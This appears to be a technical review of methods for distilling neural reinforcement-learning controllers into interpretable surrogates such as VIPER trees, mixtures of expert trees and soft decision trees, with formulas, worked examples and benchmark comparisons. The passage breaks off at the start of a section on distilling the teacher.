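# Richer surrogates for neural controllers: mixtures of expert trees, soft trees, local models and modular programs

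## Distilling a controller into a tree, and where return is lost

A control policy is a rule that picks the next action for a system such as a robot, a vehicle or a power grid. It takes in the state, a list of numbers describing the system at one moment, and outputs an action, which may be one of a few options (push left, push right) or a set of continuous quantities such as a robot's joint torques. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error, each action leads to a new state and a numerical reward. The policy's return is the total reward over one episode, which training adjusts the policy to increase. Researchers compare methods on a set of simulated tasks. CartPole, among the easiest, has four state variables (the position and speed of a cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole it balances) and two actions. HalfCheetah and Walker2d,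 in which robots have to run and walk respectively, each have 17 state variables and six torques.

The policy is usually a neural network, which is hard to inspect. A person who can read a policy can sometimes repair it. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extracted a small tree program from a network that plays the video game Pong. They found that one of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's, since the two are almost perfectly correlated in normal play. When they changed the test to use the ball's height, the program played as well as before and kept working against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball.

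The other motive is to verify the controller formally. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, wanted to estimate the chance of a collision among five to seven simulated drones. Verifying neural networks is NP-hard, and interactions between agents make it harder still, so they fitted a decision tree to each drone's network and passed the trees to a model checker. In both projects, the network is the teacher, the tree is the surrogate, and fitting the tree to the network is called distillation.

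### How VIPER fits the tree

A policy can be distilled by recording the teacher at work and fitting a tree to the recording, but this tends to go wrong in control. A small error by the tree can lead to a state that the teacher never visits, so the recording has no example of what to do there. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older imitation-learning algorithm, addresses this by collecting states from the surrogate's own runs. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 distilled policies and found DAgger clearly better than plain recording.

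*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a wrong action can lose more return. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the states. In the opening round the current policy is the teacher; from then on it is the latest tree.
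2. Label each recorded state with the action the teacher would take there, and add the labelled states to the pool from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state s the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a now and following the teacher afterwards; V(s) is the return to expect from following the teacher throughout.
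4. Draw a new training set from the pool, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fit a tree to it with CART, the classic algorithm that grows a tree greedily, one split at a time.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

The weight measures how much return the worst action would lose compared with the best. Suppose a pole stands nearly upright and the two pushes have action values of 200 and 198. The weight is 2, and a wrong label there does little harm. When the pole is about to fall, the values might be 200 and 10, giving a weight of 190. The second state then appears 95 times as often in the training set, so CART favors splits that label it correctly. When the teacher has no action values, VIPER uses the teacher's log probability for each action instead. With continuous actions, the minimum can't be taken over a finite list,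 and the method of Kohler and colleagues drops the weights and runs ordinary DAgger.

Studies disagree about how much this popular weighting helps. On a version of Pong with seven state variables, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score with VIPER and one of 7,967 with DAgger. On the standard Atari game, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of equal size did equally well on average with either method. They suggest that the results may differ because they used different splits or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

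### How much a single tree loses

On easy tasks, distilling a controller into a tree often loses no return. Bastani and colleagues got a perfect return on cart-pole, a classic control problem, with a tree of three nodes (one test and two leaves). In the 2025 experiments of Kohler and colleagues, surrogates almost always matched their teachers on classic control problems, but on average they fell short on the simulated robots of MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

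*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) provides the most convenient recent baseline. Ringer and Tokic distilled ten networks, trained with four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, TD3 and DQN), into trees of at most 1,024 leaves each. They used the 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues rather than plain VIPER. The returns below are for the trees before pruning.

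| Task | Teacher's algorithm | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |
| Swimmer | TD3 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Acrobot | PPO | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| MountainCar | DQN | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| MountainCar, continuous | SAC | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| CartPole | PPO | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
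| LunarLander, continuous | SAC | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |

The trees keep 56% of the teacher's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. On the other tasks they lose little or nothing, and on discrete LunarLander the tree's return is well above the teacher's.

Ringer and Tokic say that the two large losses are "probably" due to the limit on leaves, but they did not test this by growing bigger trees on those tasks. An older result from Bastani and colleagues gives their explanation some support. A tree of 9,757 nodes, roughly 4,900 leaves, distilled from a half-cheetah teacher had a return of 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189. But that teacher's return was less than half that of Ringer and Tokic's teacher, and a weaker policy may be easier to copy. Kohler and colleagues report contrary evidence from small trees, which matched their HalfCheetah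 teacher but also failed on Walker2d. These trees could compare the difference of two state variables with a threshold, a restricted kind of oblique split.

So the kind of split seems to matter as well as the number. An axis-aligned split compares one variable with a threshold, so in two dimensions its boundary is a vertical or horizontal line. If the right moment to push depends on angle plus angular speed, the true boundary is diagonal. One oblique split can represent that boundary, while axis-aligned splits can only approximate it with a staircase. On the Atari games, no axis-aligned tree that Kohler and colleagues tried came close to the teacher's performance, even with many nodes.

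Continuous actions make distillation harder still, because each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one constant action. Three torque levels at each of six joints give 729 combinations, so a tree with 1,024 leaves has few to spare for distinguishing states. Part of the loss may also come from the fitting procedure, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size.

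### Return and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's actions match the teacher's. For discrete actions it is a simple share:

fidelity = (states where tree and teacher choose the same action) / (all states tested)

Farooq and Iqbal measured 97.9% agreement between tree and network on 20,000 held-out examples. Their episodes run for up to 200 steps, so at that rate a drone's tree would differ from its network about four times in a full-length episode. Whether this matters depends on where those differences occur.

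Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which selecting a surrogate by fidelity to the teacher yields one that earns nothing. The teacher walks left along a corridor and, at the far end, must take a different action to collect a reward of T. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the teacher almost everywhere but never takes that last action, so it gets no reward. Another surrogate always goes right and disagrees with the teacher in a large share of states, yet it collects a reward only slightly smaller than T at the other end.

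A tree can also match its teacher's return and still behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) distilled an inverted-pendulum controller into a tree of depth seven. Both balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in 50 out of 50 episodes, but the teacher applied smooth forces while the tree switched rapidly between opposite ones, which would cause wear on a real machine. Only this qualitative finding deserves much weight, because the paper is a student project and the pole angles it reports contradict its own failure limit. The switching is also what one would expect from a policy with constant leaves.

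### Gap closed

To compare richer surrogates across tasks with very different reward scales, it helps to ask what part of the single tree's loss each one wins back:

gap closed = (richer surrogate's return − plain tree's return) / (teacher's return − plain tree's return)

Suppose the teacher's return is 300, the plain tree's is 150 and the richer surrogate's is 270. The surrogate recovers 120 of the 150 points the tree lost, so it closes 80% of the gap. A value of 0% means no improvement on the tree, and 100% means the surrogate matches the teacher's return.

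The measure is meaningful only when the teacher's return is clearly higher than the tree's. In Ringer and Tokic's table, the gap on Acrobot is 2 points and the spreads are 25 and 44, so a surrogate that earned −80 would close "300%" of the gap. On discrete LunarLander, the teacher earns 149 and the tree 233, so the denominator is negative and higher returns give lower scores. A surrogate earning 260, better than both, would score −32%, while one earning 200, worse than the tree, would score 39%. In such cases one should report the returns of the teacher, tree and surrogate and omit the percentage.

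Using few training seeds can also distort the comparison, though less obviously. On Walker2d, a surrogate earning 3,000 would close 56% of the gap between the table's tree and the neural controller. If another seed had produced a tree with a mean of 2,400, the same surrogate would close 40%. The choice of plain tree matters for the same reason, since almost any surrogate looks good against a deliberately tiny tree.

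Selection can also inflate reported returns. VIPER keeps the best of many trees, and most experimenters keep the best of many settings. If they report the same score they used to pick the winner, it reflects luck as well as quality. In the earlier example, the teacher's return is 300 and the tree's is 150. If ten richer surrogates all have a true return of 250, each measured with a standard error of 20, the highest of the ten scores will be about 281 on average. The selected surrogate would then appear to close 87% of the gap between tree and teacher, when it really closes 67%. Running the selected policy on new episodes avoids this bias. Kohler and colleagues did this by choosing the best policy of each class, running it for 100 new episodes, and reporting those returns.

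### When the surrogate beats its teacher

LunarLander is not the only such case. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) used PPO to train a teacher network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations by reconnecting lines and substations. The paper distilled the teacher into a tree with 100 leaves and, separately, into a forest of 100 larger trees. Over 100 held-out episodes, the tree had a mean reward of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the teacher. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, and the teacher did so in 37.

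The paper offers three explanations for why the tree outperformed the network it was copied from. First, the network's training had stopped early enough that it still chose among its 219 actions with a good deal of randomness, so it sometimes took a poor action when a better one was nearly as probable. The tree always chooses the same action in the same state, which in effect removes this noise. Second, the tree's training data included only states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit, so the tree used its few leaves for decisions that had consequences. Third, the tree relied mostly on which element was connected to which busbar, whereas the network relied on line loadings, and the connections may be the better guide in this grid.

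These explanations are plausible but untested. The randomness explanation would be easy to check by having the teacher always take its most probable action. If that closed most of the gap, less of the improvement would be due to the tree itself. The result also comes from one half-trained teacher on one small grid, and a surrogate that beats its teacher is often a sign that the teacher had room to improve.

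In the same experiment, higher fidelity did not bring higher return. The tree chose the teacher's most probable action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%, yet their mean rewards were practically identical. Despite the higher reward, the tree was not always safe. In one episode that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

### Richer surrogates, with and without a teacher

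When one tree does fall short, splitting the task between several trees can help. For the Atari game Tennis, Kohler and colleagues found no single tree of up to 64 nodes that matched the network. They split the game by hand according to which side of the net the player was on, extracted a 32-node tree for each side, and wrote a one-line rule to choose between them. Together, the two trees did better than the single 64-node tree.

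There are four main ways to make a surrogate richer. A mixture of expert trees uses several trees and a gate that selects which one acts, automating what was done by hand in Tennis. A soft tree sends each state down both branches of every node, weighted by probabilities, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. A collection of local controllers divides the state space into regions and gives each region a simple policy, often a linear one, so the action can vary smoothly within it. A modular or hierarchical program expresses the policy as code, with conditions, modes and sometimes loops or subroutines.

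One can also train a readable policy without a teacher, by letting it act in the environment and improving it from the rewards. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, do this with SYMPOL, a method that trains an ordinary axis-aligned tree with PPO. They object that distillation optimises one policy and deploys another, and that return is lost in between. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports further experiments with SYMPOL and finds large losses of this kind on several tasks. However, the distilled trees in those experiments had depths of five and eight, which allow at most 32 and 256 leaves, so the result is only weak evidence about trees of the size VIPER usually grows. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*,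 also train the whole tree directly and claim only that their method is competitive with imitation.

A soft tree trained directly from rewards must still be hardened before it can be read as a set of definite rules, and hardening can lower its return even though no teacher was involved. A directly trained policy also has no fidelity to report, because it imitates nothing. Any "gap closed" figure compares it with a separately trained network, which may have had a different budget of experience.

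## Fitting a mixture of expert trees

MoËT (mixture of expert trees) distils a teacher's policy by fitting several trees and their gate together, using states the teacher has labelled. *MoËT* (Vasić, Petrović and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and tests it on six tasks. An earlier version from 2019 describes the same method and tests it on five of them.

### The mixture and its gate

Mixtures of experts date from 1991. In MoËT the experts are ordinary axis-aligned decision trees, and the gate gives each one a weight that depends on the state. For a state x and an action y, the mixture gives the action this probability:

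P(y | x) = g₁(x) P₁(y | x) + g₂(x) P₂(y | x) + … + g_E(x) P_E(y | x)

E is the number of experts. P_j(y | x) is the probability that tree j assigns to action y, which is the share of y among the training examples in the leaf that x reaches. The gate's weight for tree j in that state is g_j(x), and it comes from a softmax over linear functions:

g_j(x) = exp(θ_j · x) / [exp(θ₁ · x) + … + exp(θ_E · x)]

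Each expert j has a vector θ_j, which contains a coefficient for each state variable and a constant. The expert's score is the sum of the state variables multiplied by their coefficients, plus the constant. A softmax turns the experts' scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 1.00 and 0.15 become weights of 0.70 and 0.30.

Two experts have equal weight in states where their scores are equal. Because each score is a weighted sum of the state variables, these states form a straight line in two dimensions, or a flat surface in more, which can lie at any angle. The borders between experts can therefore be oblique, even though every split inside a tree is axis-aligned.

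### One round of training

Each tree should specialize in the states it handles best, but which states those are depends on what the trees have learned so far. MoËT gets around this with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method that alternates between estimating which expert accounts for each example and refitting the model to those estimates. The estimate is called a responsibility. For expert j and example i, where y_i is the teacher's action in state x_i, it is

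h_ij = g_j(x_i) P_j(y_i | x_i) / [g₁(x_i) P₁(y_i | x_i) + … + g_E(x_i) P_E(y_i | x_i)]

Suppose the gate gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in some state, and the experts assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 to the teacher's action. The products of weight and probability are 0.14 and 0.27, which sum to 0.41. The responsibilities are therefore 0.14/0.41 = 0.34 and 0.27/0.41 = 0.66. The second expert gets about two thirds of the example despite its lower gate weight, because it predicts the teacher's action much better.

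Anyone writing their own code should take this formula from Equation 4 of the paper, because the algorithm listing in the 2019 version mistakenly uses the gate's parameters in the numerator instead of the expert's. The listing in the journal version is correct.

Training then runs as follows.

1. Set the gate's coefficients at random.
2. Compute every expert's responsibility for every labelled state.
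3. Fit each expert's tree to the whole dataset, using its responsibilities as weights.
4. Change the gate's coefficients by one gradient step, so that its weights move toward the responsibilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of epochs.

The trees and the gate can take turns because of the form of the quantity that EM tries to increase:

Σ_i Σ_j h_ij log g_j(x_i) + Σ_i Σ_j h_ij log P_j(y_i | x_i)

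With the responsibilities fixed, the gate's coefficients appear only in the left-hand sum, and each tree appears only in its own terms on the right.

Step 3 needs a change to CART, which normally counts examples. CART looks for splits that lower the Gini index, a measure of how mixed the labels in a node are. If p_a is the share of the node's examples with action a, the index is 1 − Σ p_a², so a node with only one action scores 0. MoËT replaces the counts with sums of responsibilities:

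p_a = (sum of h over the node's examples with action a) / (sum of h over all the node's examples)

For example, a node might contain four states. The teacher pushes left in two of them, for which the expert's responsibilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and right in the other two, for which they are 0.2 and 0.1. Without weighting, each action has a share of one half, and the Gini index is 0.5. With weighting, the shares are 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 and 0.3/2.0 = 0.15, and the index falls to 0.255. A split can now reduce the impurity by less, because the two states where the teacher pushes right mostly belong to another expert. The leaf probabilities P_j use the same weighted shares.

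For each example, the gradient in step 4 changes expert j's coefficients in proportion to (h_ij − g_j(x_i)) times the state. In the two-expert example, the differences are 0.34 − 0.70 = −0.36 and 0.66 − 0.30 = +0.36, so the gate shifts weight from the first expert to the second in that state and in similar ones.

*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) describes MoDT, which instead fits a linear regression to the same differences and adds a fraction of the resulting coefficients to the gate. MoDT also weights the examples for each tree by the gate's output alone instead of the responsibilities. Training took between 0.1 and 1.4 seconds on datasets of 150 to 4,177 examples.

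For control, Vasić and colleagues ran the whole procedure inside VIPER in place of fitting a single tree. They used 40 rounds of data collection with at most 200,000 training samples, and allowed up to 50, 100 or 500 epochs per fit. Fitting a mixture therefore takes much more computation than fitting a single tree. With eight experts and 50 epochs per round, 40 rounds require 16,000 tree fits, compared with 40 for standard VIPER.

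In the first epoch there are no trees to supply likelihoods, so the natural choice is to compute the responsibilities from the gate's weights alone. In deep trees, many leaves contain a single action and give every other action a probability of exactly zero. If every expert gives the teacher's action zero probability in some state, the responsibilities become 0/0. A small minimum probability for each action in every leaf prevents this. One should also watch the likelihood during training. Standard EM never lowers it, but here it can fall because CART grows trees greedily and may return one that fits worse than the last.

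### Soft or hard gate, number of experts, depth

The soft version of MoËT picks the action with the highest probability under the full mixture. The hard version, which Vasić and colleagues call MoËTh, uses only the expert with the largest gate weight. The two versions can therefore pick different actions. Suppose the gate weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first tree assigns probability 1 to going left, and the other two assign probability 1 to going right. The soft version goes right and the hard version goes left.

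The hard version is easier to read because a single tree explains each decision. It is also the version that Vasić and colleagues translate for an SMT solver. The translation needs no exponentials, because the expert with the largest weight is also the one with the largest linear score.

They argue that hardening the gate does little harm, since training tends to assign each region almost entirely to one expert. Their control results mostly support this, although on Acrobot the soft mixtures had better return and fidelity than the hard ones. The journal version also includes three ordinary classification datasets. On one of them, German credit, a single tree had an accuracy of 63.7%, the soft mixture 68.7% and the hard mixture 63.8%, so hardening removed almost all of the gain. One should therefore score the hard version separately rather than assume it performs as well as the soft one.

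Brüggenjürgen and colleagues recommend two to five expert trees of depth 2 to keep them readable, since a depth-2 tree has at most seven nodes, about as many items as people can hold in mind. They also offer a gate that uses only two state variables, so it can be drawn as a map of regions. This gate came within two percentage points of the full gate on five of their eight classification datasets, but lost ten points on a dataset about cars.

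Vasić and colleagues searched much larger models, with up to 32 experts on Pong and depths up to 29. Few of these are readable. One mixture they selected for LunarLander has eight trees of depth 17, each with up to 131,072 leaves.

At the other extreme, an expert can have depth 0, which makes it a single leaf that always takes the same action. The gate alone then determines the action. A mixture like this needs at least one expert for every action the policy uses, so two experts are enough for CartPole but not for LunarLander, which has four actions.

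### A diagonal boundary on a grid

Vasić and colleagues motivate the method with a small gridworld. An agent starts at a random position on an N × N grid and can leave through doors on the left or right side. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, so the agent should leave as quickly as possible. The best policy is to go left from any cell below the diagonal and right from any cell above it. They used this policy as the teacher instead of a neural network.

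On a 5 × 5 grid, VIPER needed a tree of depth 3 with nine nodes to copy the policy exactly, and the staircase gets longer as the grid grows. For grids of size 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the trees had 11, 13, 15, 17 and 21 nodes.

The mixture needed three nodes for every grid. Its gate learned the line 1.06x + 1.11y = 4, roughly the diagonal of the 5 × 5 grid, and its two experts were single leaves, one for left and one for right.

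This shows the value of an oblique boundary, but the experts only supply a label on each side of the line. A single tree with one oblique split and two leaves would also have three nodes and represent the same policy.

### The comparison with VIPER

The 2019 experiments covered CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar, LunarLander and Pong, and the journal version added Pendulum. The teacher was a small policy-gradient network on CartPole, a DQN on Pong and a DQN variant on the other tasks.

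To avoid comparing the mixtures with trees that were too small, Vasić and colleagues trained at least five VIPER trees at every maximum depth and looked for the "saturation depth", where return and fidelity stopped improving. It ranged from 8 on CartPole to 30 on Pong. They then trained mixtures with many combinations of number of experts, expert depth and training settings.

They kept the models that no other model beat on both return and fidelity (the Pareto front), first within each class and then across all classes together. They then reran the selected models on new episodes. Each score is a mean over 100 episodes, or 250 on CartPole.

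The table shows the mixture with the highest return on each task's overall front. Fidelity is from the original selection.

| Task | Teacher's return | VIPER's saturation depth | Best mixture | Return when selected | Return on new episodes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200.0 | 8 | 2 experts, depth 0, soft | 200.0 | 200.0 | 99.8% |
| Acrobot | −68.6 | 15 | 16 experts, depth 0, soft | −68.7 | −70.7 | 90.7% |
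| MountainCar | −105.3 | 12 | 6 experts, depth 1, hard | −96.8 | −99.8 | 91.2% |
| LunarLander | 190.9 | 20 | 7 experts, depth 0, hard | 261.9 | 248.0 | 54.7% |
| Pong | 21.0 | 30 | 16 experts, depth 21, soft | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.6% |
| Pendulum | −158.1 | 20 | 2 experts, depth 12, hard | −120.3 | −177.0 | 97.9% |

The most striking result is on LunarLander, where the hard mixture had a return above 260 when selected, compared with about 215 for the best VIPER tree and 190.9 for the teacher. On CartPole, the mixtures agreed with the teacher in more than 99% of states, compared with 97% for VIPER, but the higher fidelity did not affect return because all three classes reached the maximum of 200.

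Vasić and colleagues conclude that mixtures outperform VIPER in most cases, in both return and fidelity. Their results support the fidelity claim fairly well, but the tasks are not a good test of return, because a single tree loses very little return that a richer surrogate could recover. VIPER already reaches the maximum return on CartPole and Pong, and it does better than the teacher on LunarLander and MountainCar. Acrobot may be an exception, since the mixtures nearly matched the teacher there and beat VIPER, but the published results tables don't include a VIPER tree for that task.

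MountainCar was almost a tie. On new episodes, the best mixture scored −97.9 and a VIPER tree of depth 5 scored −98.2.

In the second set of Pendulum episodes, the selected mixture that had originally scored highest came last of the five, and the one that had scored lowest (−170.0) came first with −130.1. The original differences were evidently mostly noise, and Vasić and colleagues call the Pendulum results inconclusive.

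Noise of this kind favors whichever class has more candidates. On LunarLander, Vasić and colleagues list values for the number of experts, depth, learning rate, learning-rate decay and epochs that allow 6,174 combinations. VIPER had 10 to 70 trees at each of 20 depths up to saturation. VIPER's score of 215 also predates the re-run, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the mixture's 248.

A stronger single-tree baseline than VIPER may also exist, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* argues.

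### Do the experts matter, or only the oblique boundaries?

On CartPole, the best mixture has two experts of depth 0. Vasić and colleagues write out an equivalent program: push right if

2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole angular velocity > −1

and push left otherwise. This is one oblique split. It beats VIPER's depth-6 tree in fidelity because the teacher's own boundary is close to a slanted plane.

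The LunarLander winner has seven linear scores, with a fixed action for each, and takes the action attached to the highest score. It doesn't contain any real trees either. The best mixture on Acrobot has the same structure with 16 scores.

Expert depth affects scores considerably on LunarLander, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect if the trees were the source of the gain. The ten mixtures on the overall front have the following average scores, grouped by expert depth.

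| Depth of the experts | Mixtures | Fidelity when selected | Mean return when selected | Mean return on new episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 74–79% | 220 | 188 |
| 3 | 1 | 63% | 254 | 257 |
| 0 | 3 | 55–67% | 248 | 240 |

The mixtures with deep trees copied the teacher best and earned about as much as the teacher on new episodes. The high returns came from simple mixtures that disagreed with the teacher in at least a third of states, so better imitation can't explain the gain over the teacher. Part of the gain probably comes from selection, since VIPER keeps the policy with the best return from 40 rounds and Vasić and colleagues then kept the best of many settings. Repeating this selection enough times amounts to searching for good policies near the teacher.

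Simple policies also seem to do well on LunarLander in general. Ringer and Tokic pruned their tree for the continuous version from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its return fell only from 237 to 206. Their plain tree for the discrete version, which had no gate or experts, even outperformed its teacher.

One result supports using trees as experts. The soft mixture with six experts of depth 3 had the highest return on new episodes, 257 compared with 248 for the best depth-0 mixture. But this difference of 9 could easily be chance. If returns vary by about 58 points between episodes, as Ringer and Tokic report for their LunarLander tree, each mean has a standard error of about 6.

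There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that experts add a new ability, because a single tree with oblique splits can in principle represent any hard mixture. With two experts, the top node tests which score is higher, and the two expert trees sit below it. With seven experts, six comparisons in a row find the highest score, and each comparison is an oblique split.

The mixture can still be the better choice in practice. A full tree of the comparisons between seven experts could take up to 63 nodes, while the gate has seven rows of coefficients. Good oblique splits are also hard to find because gradient methods cannot adjust the weights of the hard yes-or-no test at each node, as *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) explains. MoËT's gate avoids this problem because it is smooth during training.

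Kohler and colleagues avoid gradients by giving the tree extra inputs to split on, such as the difference between two variables. The number of these inputs grows quickly with the number of variables. A state with 17 variables has 136 pairs, and fitting their oblique trees ran out of memory on some Atari games. A gate with four experts needs only 72 coefficients for the same 17 variables and isn't limited to differences between pairs.

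Neither Vasić and colleagues nor Brüggenjürgen and colleagues include a baseline of a single oblique tree distilled from the same teacher. In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) distilled shallow axis-aligned and oblique trees from reinforcement-learning agents on classic control problems. The trees performed well when the data was collected iteratively, which makes it less likely that such problems require a gate and several experts. However, they did not compare their trees with MoËT.

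The best counterevidence comes from Tennis, where Kohler and colleagues did better with two trees than with a single oblique tree of the same total size. The division itself seems to have helped, because play on the two sides of the net requires different rules. But this is only one game, and a person chose the division.

A fair test would distill four surrogates from one teacher: an axis-aligned tree, a gate with depth-0 experts, a single oblique tree and a full mixture. Each would get the same number of training runs and be scored on new episodes. If the oblique tree matched the mixture, the experts would be unnecessary. Someone fitting a surrogate can try them in nearly the same order. The gate with depth-0 experts is easy to try, and it was the best mixture Vasić and colleagues found on three of the six tasks. Adding trees makes sense only if they raise the return on new episodes, or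 if the surrogate has to stay close to the teacher, for example to explain the teacher's behavior.

### Harder tasks and later work

The six tasks are small, with discrete actions and, in all but Pong, at most eight state variables. Pendulum normally takes any torque between −2 and 2, but Vasić and colleagues reduced the choice to −2, 0 and 2. The method needs discrete actions because the Gini index and the leaf probabilities assume a finite list of actions. HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where single trees lose about half the teacher's return, would require regression trees and a likelihood for continuous actions instead.

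No one seems to have published an independent replication of the return results, or a distilled mixture of trees for tasks this difficult. The method's closest successors are used for ordinary classification instead.

Brüggenjürgen and colleagues compared mixtures of three depth-2 experts (at most 21 nodes in total) with single trees of depth 2 to 4 (at most 31 nodes) on eight datasets. The mixtures had higher test accuracy on six. For defects in steel plates, the mixture with a two-variable gate reached 68%, against 61% for the best single tree. For students' exam results, the mixture did worse, with 45% against 51%. They tried 500 settings for each mixture but left the single trees at their defaults, so tuning may explain some of the advantage. They also found that when one tree suits the data, the mixture usually collapses into one tree, however many experts the user requests.

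In a further extension, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, allow different kinds of experts in one mixture: shallow trees, linear classifiers and classifiers with curved, quadratic boundaries. They argue that even with an oblique gate, a tree must still use steps to approximate any slanted or curved boundary within its region. They report accuracy competitive with that of mixtures made only of trees, but they tested no control tasks.

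Work on continuous control has kept the gate but uses experts other than trees. *SMOSE* (2024) uses a hard gate over eight shallow experts on six MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah and Walker2d. It trains the gate and experts directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and does not include a distilled tree as a baseline. An extra term in the training objective spreads the work among the experts, which guards against the kind of collapse that Brüggenjürgen and colleagues observed. One of the policies has 1,872 parameters and uses 360 of them for each decision. *SMOSE* reports higher returns than earlier interpretable methods and a smaller gap to neural policies. This is good evidence for hard gates on harder tasks, but it provides little evidence about trees as experts.

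*ORCAID* (2026) handles continuous actions with a single tree instead of a mixture, using oblique splits and a linear function of the state in each leaf. At each node, the algorithm first fits a linear regression to the actions. If the error is small enough, the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise, it draws many random sets of states, computes the flat boundary that passes through each set, and keeps the boundary that leaves the smallest regression error on its two sides. This search uses no gate or gradients.

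## Training a soft tree from a neural controller

MoËT alternates between two kinds of fitting because gradient descent can adjust its gate but not the hard tests inside its trees. In a soft tree, every test is a smooth gate, so gradient descent can fit the splits and the leaves together. Later work on control has mostly used the version that Frosst and Hinton developed for classification in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017).

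### Gates, paths and leaves

Node i takes a weighted sum of the state variables, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability with a sigmoid:

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i · x + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Node i sends state x left with probability p_i(x) and right with probability 1 − p_i(x). Training sets its weights w_i and constant b_i. Each node is therefore an oblique split with a blurred boundary, and a state on the boundary goes each way with probability one half.

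The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Take a tree of depth 2 whose root sends a state left with probability 0.8. The root's left child sends it left with probability 0.6, and the right child with probability 0.3. The four leaves then have these probabilities:

- left, left: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- left, right: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- right, left: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
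- right, right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed probability Q_ℓ(a) for every action a, computed by a softmax over learned numbers. The leaf uses the same probabilities for every state that reaches it, which is why Frosst and Hinton call the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots". The model closely resembles a MoËT mixture with experts of depth 0, except that a tree of sigmoids replaces the single softmax gate.

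The factor β is the inverse temperature, and raising it sharpens the gates. If the weighted sum plus the constant is 0.5, the gate outputs 0.62 at β = 1, 0.92 at β = 5 and 0.99 at β = 10. Training can also sharpen a gate by making its weights larger, so β mainly controls how sharp the gates are at the start and how quickly they sharpen during training.

### Averaging the leaves or following one path

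There are two ways to get an action from the tree. One is to average all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities:

π(a | x) = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Q_ℓ(a)

Here P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ. The other is to use only the leaf with the highest probability. The two can give different actions. Suppose that in the depth-2 example the first leaf gives "push left" a probability of 0.2 and the other three give it 0.9. The average is 0.48 × 0.2 + 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.56, so the averaged tree pushes left, but the first leaf, which is the most likely, pushes right.

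Frosst and Hinton found averaging over the leaves marginally more accurate, but they used the likeliest leaf because it is much easier to explain. In a tree of depth 5, the path to one leaf has five gates, while the average depends on all 31. The average also contains sigmoids, which make more work for an SMT solver.

Taking the more probable branch at each node does not always lead to the most probable leaf. If the root goes left with probability 0.55 and the left child splits evenly, the two leaves on the left each have probability 0.275. If the right child sends 95% of its share to one leaf, that leaf has probability of about 0.43.

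Averaging the leaves also lets continuous actions change smoothly with the state, whereas an ordinary tree jumps from one constant to another. For example, two leaves with torques of −1 and +1 produce a torque of 0 when the gate weights them equally and 0.2 when it gives the second leaf a weight of 0.6. This smoothness might prevent the rapid switching that Al-Tamari and Kadour saw in their distilled pendulum controller, but the experiments described in this section did not test this because they all used discrete actions.

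### Distilling the teacher

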